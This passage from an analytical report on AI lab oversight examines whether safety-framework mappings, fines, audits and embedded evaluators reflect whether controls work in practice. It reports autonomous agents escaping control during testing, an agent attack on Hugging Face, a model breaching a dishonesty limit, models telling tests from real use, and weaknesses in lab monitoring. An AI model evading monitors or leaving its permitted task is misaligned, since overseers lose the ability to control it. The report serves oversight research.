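The fine makes matches more reliable in both cases. But if the lab also withdraws claims, a mapper checking 200 controls would find only 35 matches instead of 70, and would learn little from the 165 gaps. This assumes the mapper notices the withdrawals. If the lab replaces "will" with "may" and the mapper still awards a match, failing controls will get matches as well as working ones, and most of the gain in reliability could disappear.

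The size of the fine matters too. Suppose that keeping a promise to use outside testers would delay a model and cost the lab $5 million. Even if officials caught every breach, the lab would lose less money by breaking the promise and paying a single $1 million fine. If keeping the promise cost only $200,000, that would be cheaper than the fine, but rewording the promise beforehand would be cheaper still.

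Labs also have reasons to word their commitments precisely. SaferAI's scorers rate "will" higher than "may", and a customer might ask for a definite commitment before signing a contract. So how a fine affects labs' wording depends on how much they lose by being vague.

### Have labs changed their wording?

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on December 19, 2025, thirteen days before SB 53 took effect. Wu (2025), in *Anthropic’s Plan to Comply With State AI Law*, reports that Anthropic was the first major company to release such a plan, and quotes the company's claim that under the law transparency commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". Anthropic had endorsed SB 53, partly because it left developers flexibility in how they implement safety measures.

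Two months later, Anthropic openly dropped its pledge to pause. Its prediction was accurate in that the company did not drop the pledge "quietly", but SB 53 did not stop the company from dropping it.

Gallagher found the compliance framework thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, which fits the prediction that fines make promises weaker. A company worried about fines might keep its legally required text modest and put its ambitious promises elsewhere. But SB 53 concerns only catastrophic risks, and a company might write a separate document just to meet the law's requirements. Anthropic also kept its older policy in place, and when its executives weakened that policy, they blamed competitors, not California.

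xAI's documents don't settle the matter either. The company softened its commitments in August 2025, before Newsom signed SB 53. It could have been preparing for the law, but SaferAI's scores for its draft and final frameworks can't distinguish this from an ordinary wish for flexibility. Its next revision came in December 2025, just before the law took effect. This is some sign that legal deadlines produce more text, though not that the text is more truthful.

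There is too little evidence to say whether SB 53 has made labs' statements more accurate or more vague. By November 2026, the law had been in force for less than a year, and only a few companies had revised their policies since it took effect. The EU code, competition and rapid changes in the models could also have affected those policies.

### The first allegations

SB 53's first test came in February 2026, when the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own Preparedness Framework required. OpenAI told Fortune it was confident it had complied, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog allegation it violated California’s new AI law* (2026). The attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing state law. No finding or fine appears to have followed.

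A decision would have mattered beyond the fine because it could have influenced how labs write their frameworks. OpenAI defended the release by saying that the passage in its framework was ambiguous, while the Midas Project argued that the company should have clarified any unclear rule beforehand. Labs will have a reason to write ambiguously if officials accept ambiguity as an excuse, but clear drafting becomes safer if officials hold companies to the ordinary reading of their words.

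The attack on Hugging Face in July was far more serious, but it fell outside SB 53's rules on disclosure and enforcement. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* cites Politico for this and adds that OpenAI itself disclosed the attack. So a law written for catastrophic risks did not cover at least one of the worst known failures of control at an AI lab.

California then turned to more general laws. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena in late September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On November 16 he sued. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced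 models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

The suit makes two claims, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The first is under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. It includes the allegation that OpenAI made misleading statements about the safety of its development and testing. The second is that unsafe testing amounted to a public nuisance.

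The state is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation it proves. It would have to prove 400 violations against a single defendant to match one maximum fine under SB 53. The state also wants the court to restrict OpenAI's conduct and make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, which could cost the company much more.

OpenAI's spokesman said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major lab has identified (Khaleej Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public*, 2026). No court has ruled on either claim.

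The nuisance claim concerns OpenAI's conduct, whatever its policies promised, so vague policies would do little to protect the company against it. The claim about misleading statements could make voluntary documents more truthful if it succeeds. No statute requires a lab to say that it follows the AI RMF, but saying so might still expose the lab to a suit if its practice is very different.

The investigation has already produced a figure that no scorecard contained. According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing. TechRadar counted only about 30 public disclosures by four labs between July and October, although the two totals may use different definitions. An official with legal powers can evidently learn things that a mapper working from public documents can't. Even so, the state complains that OpenAI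 has not answered its detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

Bonta used OpenAI's own count of loss-of-control incidents against it on the day he sued, and other labs may respond by defining such incidents more narrowly or searching less for them. A legal defence for violations that a lab discovers itself would reduce that risk, but it could also excuse a lab that kept running tests it knew were unsafe.

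From January 2027, California must publish yearly summaries of critical incidents and reports from employees. The law firm ZwillGen notes that the figures will be anonymised and aggregated. Readers will therefore see industry totals but won't be able to check whether labs with more matches to the framework had fewer incidents.

### What the new auditors must examine

A fine deters false statements only if someone can discover that they are false. In 2026, Illinois's SB 315 became the first state law to require independent audits of large frontier developers. Neither California nor New York requires them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The annual audits begin on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later.

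According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor must examine whether the developer has complied with the Act and assess the developer's internal controls for compliance. This goes beyond reading policies, but those controls may not be the ones that keep an agent contained. They might include a procedure for reporting incidents on time or a check that staff have published the right documents.

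How much of a lab's engineering the audit examines will therefore depend partly on what the lab has promised. An auditor who checked xAI's releases against its written limit on dishonesty would have found within minutes that Grok Code Fast 1 had breached it. An auditor checking OpenAI in June 2026 might have had no reason to object to the unmonitored cybersecurity evaluations unless OpenAI had promised in a policy to monitor them. If labs respond to audits by promising less, auditors will have less to test.

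Illinois tries to make the auditor independent. According to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, the bill bars the auditor from having any financial interest in the developer apart from its fee, which can't depend on the result, and requires that the auditor have access to reasonably necessary materials. CNHI reported that in May 2026 John Curran, a Republican state senator, complained that nothing in the bill would stop his next-door neighbour from being an auditor. Lawmakers then tightened the rules, and the final law requires auditors to have technical expertise in frontier AI safety. The industry group TechNet still objected that auditors would have to make highly subjective judgements. That concern is fair, since Wang's two scorers disagreed about roughly a quarter of their yes-or-no questions, but if auditors explained each judgement in writing,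 others could challenge it.

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page accord is entirely voluntary, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The companies agreed to maintain internal controls, have an internal team check them, use an independent external auditor or evaluator, and have a committee of independent directors oversee the results.

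The accord requires an external auditor to assess whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). As written, this is a better test than the one in Illinois because it directly addresses whether safety controls work. An auditor who took it seriously would ask for logs and check whether test machines are isolated in practice.

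But the company decides what it intends. If a monitor works perfectly on the runs it covers, an auditor could pass it without asking about the runs it leaves out, and those omitted runs were the weakness in OpenAI's use of chain-of-thought monitoring. The accord also refers to monitoring models "during training and deployment" but does not mention evaluations, when the July attack began. A separate promise that models won't hack systems in unintended ways probably covers evaluations, but an auditor hired to check only the monitoring might not examine them.

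The accord also names no common auditor and no single way of testing, though the companies say they will meet to develop standards (Kumari, *US AI accord*). Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the auditors. She runs a company that sells accredited AI assurance, so she would benefit from a rule requiring accreditation, but her question is reasonable. Without agreed standards, one lab's auditor might spend a month testing its controls while another's spends a day reading its policies, and both labs could say they had kept the accord.

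## What evidence would settle the question?

An auditor inside a lab could check the assumptions that outside mappers have had to make. Defenders of mapping expect most matched controls to work, and labs with better scores to have fewer incidents for a given amount of use. Sceptics expect many matched controls to fail and the scores to predict very little. Nobody seems to have published a study that tests these predictions at AI labs, but researchers could do so in at least four ways.

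| Test | Data needed | Result that favours defenders | Result that favours sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit of working controls | Six months or more of a lab's records | Controls that look good on paper nearly always operated | Controls that look good on paper often failed to operate |
| Unannounced tests | A random sample of controls with a match | Few fail | Close to half fail |
| Prediction study | Scores fixed in advance, then incidents and agent runs | Higher scores go with fewer incidents per run | Scores and incident rates are unrelated |
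| Blind review of past cases | Files on incidents and on similar runs without one | Gaps are much more common before incidents | Gaps are equally common in both |

### An audit of working controls

Accountants already separate a well-designed control from one that works. A company that stores other firms' data often hires an auditor to write a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) report on how it protects that data. In a Type I report, the auditor gives an opinion on whether the company had suitable controls in place on one date, so a company can pass with a procedure that nobody has used yet. In a Type II report, the auditor also tests whether the controls operated effectively over a period, often six or twelve months, and lists any exceptions.

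An auditor could examine a lab's incident response in the same two ways.

| Part of the control | Evidence of design on one date | Evidence of operation over six months |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | A monitor is running and sends alerts to a named team | Logs showing which agent runs the monitor covered, with a reason for each omission |
| Escalating | A rule states who must hear about an alert | Messages showing that those people heard, and when |
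| Stopping | An engineer demonstrates the stop mechanism | The time from alert to stop in each case, including nights and weekends |
| Restarting | A named manager must approve every restart | Approvals that predate the restart and identify the cause of the incident |

The auditor also has to decide whether to sample from the lab's incident register, which is the obvious source, or from other records such as network logs. At OpenAI, the register might have missed the unintended internet access that a team noticed weeks before the company opened a security incident in July 2026. An auditor who started from the network logs could have picked out the forbidden connections and asked what happened after each one.

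A small sample can miss a serious weakness. If staff fail to escalate one alert in ten, an auditor who checks 25 alerts has a 7 per cent chance of finding nothing wrong (0.9^25). The most severe alerts should be rare enough for the auditor to check them all.

Auditors would also need to agree on what counts as good evidence, and the financial industry has a useful model. In February 2026, a partnership led by the US Treasury, with executives from over 100 financial institutions, announced a Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework. It is voluntary, like NIST's AI RMF, and keeps the same four functions, but it has 230 controls, more than three for each of NIST's 72 subcategories. According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, the framework's reference guide explains each control and gives examples of "effective evidence" that a company has implemented it.

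Labs would have to write their own controls, because the financial ones are for banks, insurers and their suppliers. Of the ten controls that Mondaq summarises, the closest to incident response is Measure 2.10.1, which covers privacy risks and incidents such as data breaches, a different problem from an escaped agent. But labs could copy the format, in which people agree on the evidence for each control before looking for it.

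If an operating audit found that labs' documented controls had operated in 95 per cent of cases, sceptics could no longer say that the documents were only paper. The main weakness of this test is that they could still doubt that the controls reduced harm. An operating audit is mostly a compliance review, which checks whether a company follows its safety framework. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from an adequacy review, which checks whether the framework and its implementation are enough to control the risk.

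### Unannounced tests of matched controls

A more direct way to measure paper compliance is to test a random sample of the controls that a mapping counted as matches, without warning the staff who run them. For Manage 2.4, the item on shutting systems down, a tester could have an agent harmlessly leave its permitted task on a Saturday night and time the response. For access to model weights, a tester could request permission that the rules deny to everyone in that job. The share of sampled controls that fail estimates the share of matches that exist only on paper or don't work.

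The invented figures used earlier for a mapping by a lab's own staff show how many tests this might take. On those figures, a random sample of 40 matched controls would have about 18 failures if the sceptics are right (46 per cent) and about 7 if the defenders are (17 per cent). Ten or fewer failures would be very unlikely on the sceptics' figures, and 15 or more would be very unlikely on the defenders'. With 11 to 14 failures, the testers would need a larger sample.

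The testers should also check some controls that the mapping marked as gaps. If many of these controls turned out to be sound routines that nobody had written down, as at the startup Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos studied, mapping would be less reliable at finding real gaps, which is the use its defenders value most.

Anthropic and OpenAI have already allowed something similar. METR lists two exercises, published in March and October 2026, in which testers spent three weeks attacking each lab's systems for monitoring its own agents. They found several new vulnerabilities at Anthropic and a number at OpenAI. A mapping would probably have marked both labs as meeting the framework on monitoring, so these results slightly support the sceptics. But skilled attackers with three weeks will usually find something, and a count of vulnerabilities doesn't show how often the monitoring fails. The testers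 also chose monitoring because it matters, and nobody has tested a random selection of controls in this way.

Artificial tests may not show how a control would perform in a real emergency. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR, in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), that it is very hard to make test results informative about settings other than the one tested. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use. A planted run would therefore have to look real to the staff, and also to the model if the tester wants to see how it reacts.

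Surprising people who run live systems is also somewhat risky. Staff who have sat through many drills may treat a real alert as another drill. A few senior people would need to know about each test and be able to call it off. The testers should also write down beforehand what counts as a failure, so that nobody can argue afterwards about whether a forty-minute response was too slow.

### A prediction study

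Neither of these tests shows that a better score means less harm. To find out, researchers could publish labs' scores on a fixed date and count incidents over the following year, using one definition for all labs, such as the one for control incidents that NIST and two security agencies published in October. They would need to divide each count by the lab's number of agent runs and adjust for the share of incidents it detects and discloses. Otherwise, a lab that runs agents more often or reports more of its incidents would look more dangerous than it is.

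The biggest difficulty is the number of labs. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025. Suppose researchers score all 12 and calculate the correlation, *r*, between the scores and the incident rates. (Defenders expect it to be negative, but only its size matters here.) To test whether *r* differs from zero with *n* companies, they calculate

t = r√(n − 2) / √(1 − r²).

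With 12 companies, *t* must exceed 2.228 to be significant at the 5 per cent level. Solving for *r* gives

r = 2.228 / √(2.228² + 10) = 0.58.

Any weaker correlation in the data would count as a null result. But a true correlation of 0.58 isn't enough to make a significant result likely, because the correlation in the data would fall below the true figure about half the time. To work out what is enough, statisticians convert *r* to a quantity that varies by a roughly constant amount from sample to sample:

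z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), with a standard error of 1/√(n − 3).

With 12 companies, a study has at least an 80 per cent chance of a significant result only if the true correlation is at least 0.73. The standard error of Fisher's *z* is 1/3, and the true *z* must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors, or 0.93, which corresponds to that correlation.

| True correlation | Chance of detecting it with 12 companies | Companies needed for an 80% chance |
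|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 15% | 85 |
| 0.50 | 38% | 29 |
| 0.73 | 80% | 12 |

A correlation of 0.73 would mean that the scores accounted for more than half of the variation in incident rates (0.73² = 0.53). Even a defender of mapping shouldn't expect that much, since incidents also depend on what the models can do, what tasks they are given and luck. If the true correlation were a respectable 0.3, a study of 12 companies would miss it 85 per cent of the time, and any positive correlation it did detect would be at least 0.58, nearly double the truth. A null result would therefore be weak evidence against mapping, and the size of a positive result would be unreliable.

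Scoring 20 individual controls at each lab would help. Researchers could pair each control with the incidents it should prevent, such as limits on internet access with forbidden connections per 1,000 runs, and compare each incident rate with the average for that control across all the labs. With 12 labs, this gives 240 observations, but those from the same lab are not independent because the same managers and engineers look after many of the controls. If results within a lab have a correlation of 0.1, the 240 observations provide as much information as roughly 83 independent ones (240/(1 + 19 × 0.1)), which is almost enough to detect a true correlation of 0.3 between scores and incident rates. If the correlation within a lab is 0.3, the equivalent number falls to about 36.

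Scoring systems separately also allows comparisons within one lab, which may run a product for customers, coding agents for its own staff, and hacking evaluations, each with different protections. Such comparisons remove much of the self-selection that makes companies hard to compare, and most of the difference in openness. But the systems may still differ in other ways. OpenAI's unmonitored cybersecurity evaluations, for example, also had hacking tasks and reduced safeguards, so a high incident rate there could not be attributed to the missing monitor alone.

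The defenders' best evidence would be a consistent relationship across controls, labs and years. To refute them, sceptics would need a study with good figures for exposure and detection, large enough to find a modest relationship, that found none. Labs don't currently publish those figures, so nobody outside them could run the study properly.

### A review of past cases

Researchers could study past incidents instead of waiting a year for new ones. Doctors often study a rare disease by comparing the histories of people who already have it with those of similar people who don't, and investigators could do the same with agent runs. For each incident, they would collect the lab's files up to the day before it began, along with files on two similar runs from the same lab and month that caused no trouble. People who did not know which runs had gone wrong would then map all of them to the framework.

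The uneventful runs are essential because investigators who look hard enough can find a gap before almost any incident. Suppose the raters review 30 incidents, about as many as four labs disclosed between July and October 2026, and 60 uneventful runs. They find no working escalation rule in 18 of the 30 incident files. If they also found none in 36 of the 60 uneventful files, the share would be 60 per cent in both groups, and a missing rule would not distinguish incidents from uneventful runs. If only 18 of the uneventful files lacked one, the odds of a missing rule would be 3.5 times as high before an incident ((18/12)/(18/42)), with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 1.4 to 8.7. The gap would then be a real warning sign, although 30 incidents are too few to estimate its strength precisely.

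It would be hard to keep the raters from knowing the outcome. Anyone in the field would recognise the Hugging Face attack, even with the names removed, so less famous incidents would be more useful. Staff also tend to add notes to a file after something goes wrong, so investigators would have to recover the earlier version. Some runs classed as uneventful may have included incidents that nobody noticed, which would make the two groups look more alike than they were.

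Reviewing ninety files would take a lot of time. The three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than that of human researchers. A study meant to settle an argument about evidence could rely on agents that much only if people checked a good sample of the agents' work by hand.

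### Who is building the means?

Homewood and colleagues proposed in 2025 that companies hire outsiders to check whether they follow their own safety frameworks. A reviewer can turn a framework into a list of controls and check each one. For example, a promise to test models before release could become three checks: that the company tested the version it released, that the results came before the decision to release, and that whoever made that decision had read them.

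The proposal has several versions that differ in rigour. In the "minimalist" version, one of the four largest accounting firms reads documents such as organisation charts, uses the framework as written, and publishes only the fact that a review took place. No work has to pause if the company falls short. This version would be little better than an outsider's mapping. In the "comprehensive" version, subject experts join the accountants, the reviewers examine code and monitoring systems as well as documents, and certain work stops until the company complies in key areas. This version could serve as an audit of working controls. By May 2025, Anthropic and G42 had committed to commission compliance reviews.

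Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, go further by asking auditors to judge whether a company's practices are good enough, as well as whether it keeps its commitments. They define four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception. Brundage and colleagues describe the first level as the best of current practice and recommend the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. The third and fourth are not yet feasible. Unannounced tests would probably require at least the second level, which involves more access to private information and less reliance on the company's statements.

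They also want audit findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. This matters a great deal for AI labs, because an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. A clean report on January to June would be weak evidence about a more capable model that started running in July.

The closest thing to such access so far is the access given to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a lab. In September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both pledged to admit them and give them access like an employee's. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the main argument for doing so, that tests on a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its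 monitors cover every use of a model.

Anthropic announced its first arrangements on October 15, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. OpenAI named four assessors a month later in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Lab | Evaluator | Main task | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Broad work on risks, incidents and practices | No customer data, privileged legal material or model architecture |
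| Anthropic | SecureBio | Review of the chemical and biological part of a risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| Anthropic | Faculty, part of Accenture | Model evaluations and adversarial testing | Early stage, with more limited access |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control | Four months, with approved staff |
| OpenAI | METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR had proposed |
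| OpenAI | Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | Study of models' internal workings during training | Main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

METR's arrangement with Anthropic looks more useful for testing a mapping. Six METR staff have company hardware, desks and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their findings. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can publicly object to them.

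OpenAI's programme is more restricted than its chief executive's pledge suggested. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. This would seriously hinder an audit of incident response, because those messages would show whether a warning reached the right people. OpenAI replied that no standards for this work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list.

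The four assessments are still useful. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) includes a check on whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning of a model trying to undermine its controls, which is close to a test of a working control. But Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four assessments examines whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, as an audit of working controls would.

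Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims. This method would suit a mapping well, because each match between a lab practice and a framework item implies that a certain control exists and works. An evaluator could try to prove some of those claims wrong.

### Secrecy, cost and independence

Labs have good reasons to worry about giving outsiders access. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. Evaluators are also targets. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its public systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. Other industries reduce such risks with secure reading rooms, limits on each reviewer's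 access and records of every file a reviewer opens.

Secrecy also limits what readers can check afterwards. METR worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, assessing how far AI was speeding up AI research. It could publish its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR considered most informative, according to a German version of the report, uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers. METR warned that the public would have to rely on METR's judgement much more than was ideal.

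Results of the tests described here should need less redaction. A result such as "Nine of 40 matched controls failed" does not reveal how a lab trains its models. The details of each failure could help an attacker, so the lab should have time to fix the problems before the evaluator publishes those details.

The cost of testing would be noticeable but not enormous. METR's exercise at Anthropic took one person three weeks. At that rate, testing 40 controls would take one person 120 weeks, or a team of five about six months, and many controls would be quicker to test than a monitoring system. Anthropic expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The objection about cost is stronger for small companies, because some of the costs that Homewood and colleagues list, such as managers'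 time to negotiate terms, don't shrink with the size of the review. A small developer could start with the few controls that matter most for severe harm. Finding enough qualified people may be harder than paying them, and Brundage and colleagues count growth without a loss of quality among the most urgent challenges.

The objection about independence is the hardest to answer, because the labs choose their evaluators. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work, and the two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess. Anthropic has compared embedded evaluators to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks but admits that the parallel is imperfect, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs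 indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. One important difference is that a bank can't choose its examiners or end their stay.

Evaluators also depend on staff who are willing to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), and one said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this account. Whoever is right, an auditor who interviews OpenAI staff should expect some to be careful about what they say and give more weight to logs.

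Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between audit and industry jobs. They also want a body that oversees auditors and can withdraw their accreditation, like the one that supervises auditors of American public companies. Such a body would take time to set up, but letting the evaluator choose the sample is a simpler protection that is available now. If 30 per cent of a lab's matched controls fail, and the lab can keep half of the failing ones out of the test, the measured failure rate drops to about 18 per cent (15/85). That is close to the defenders' figure of 17, and an honest evaluator would report it without knowing the sample was biased.
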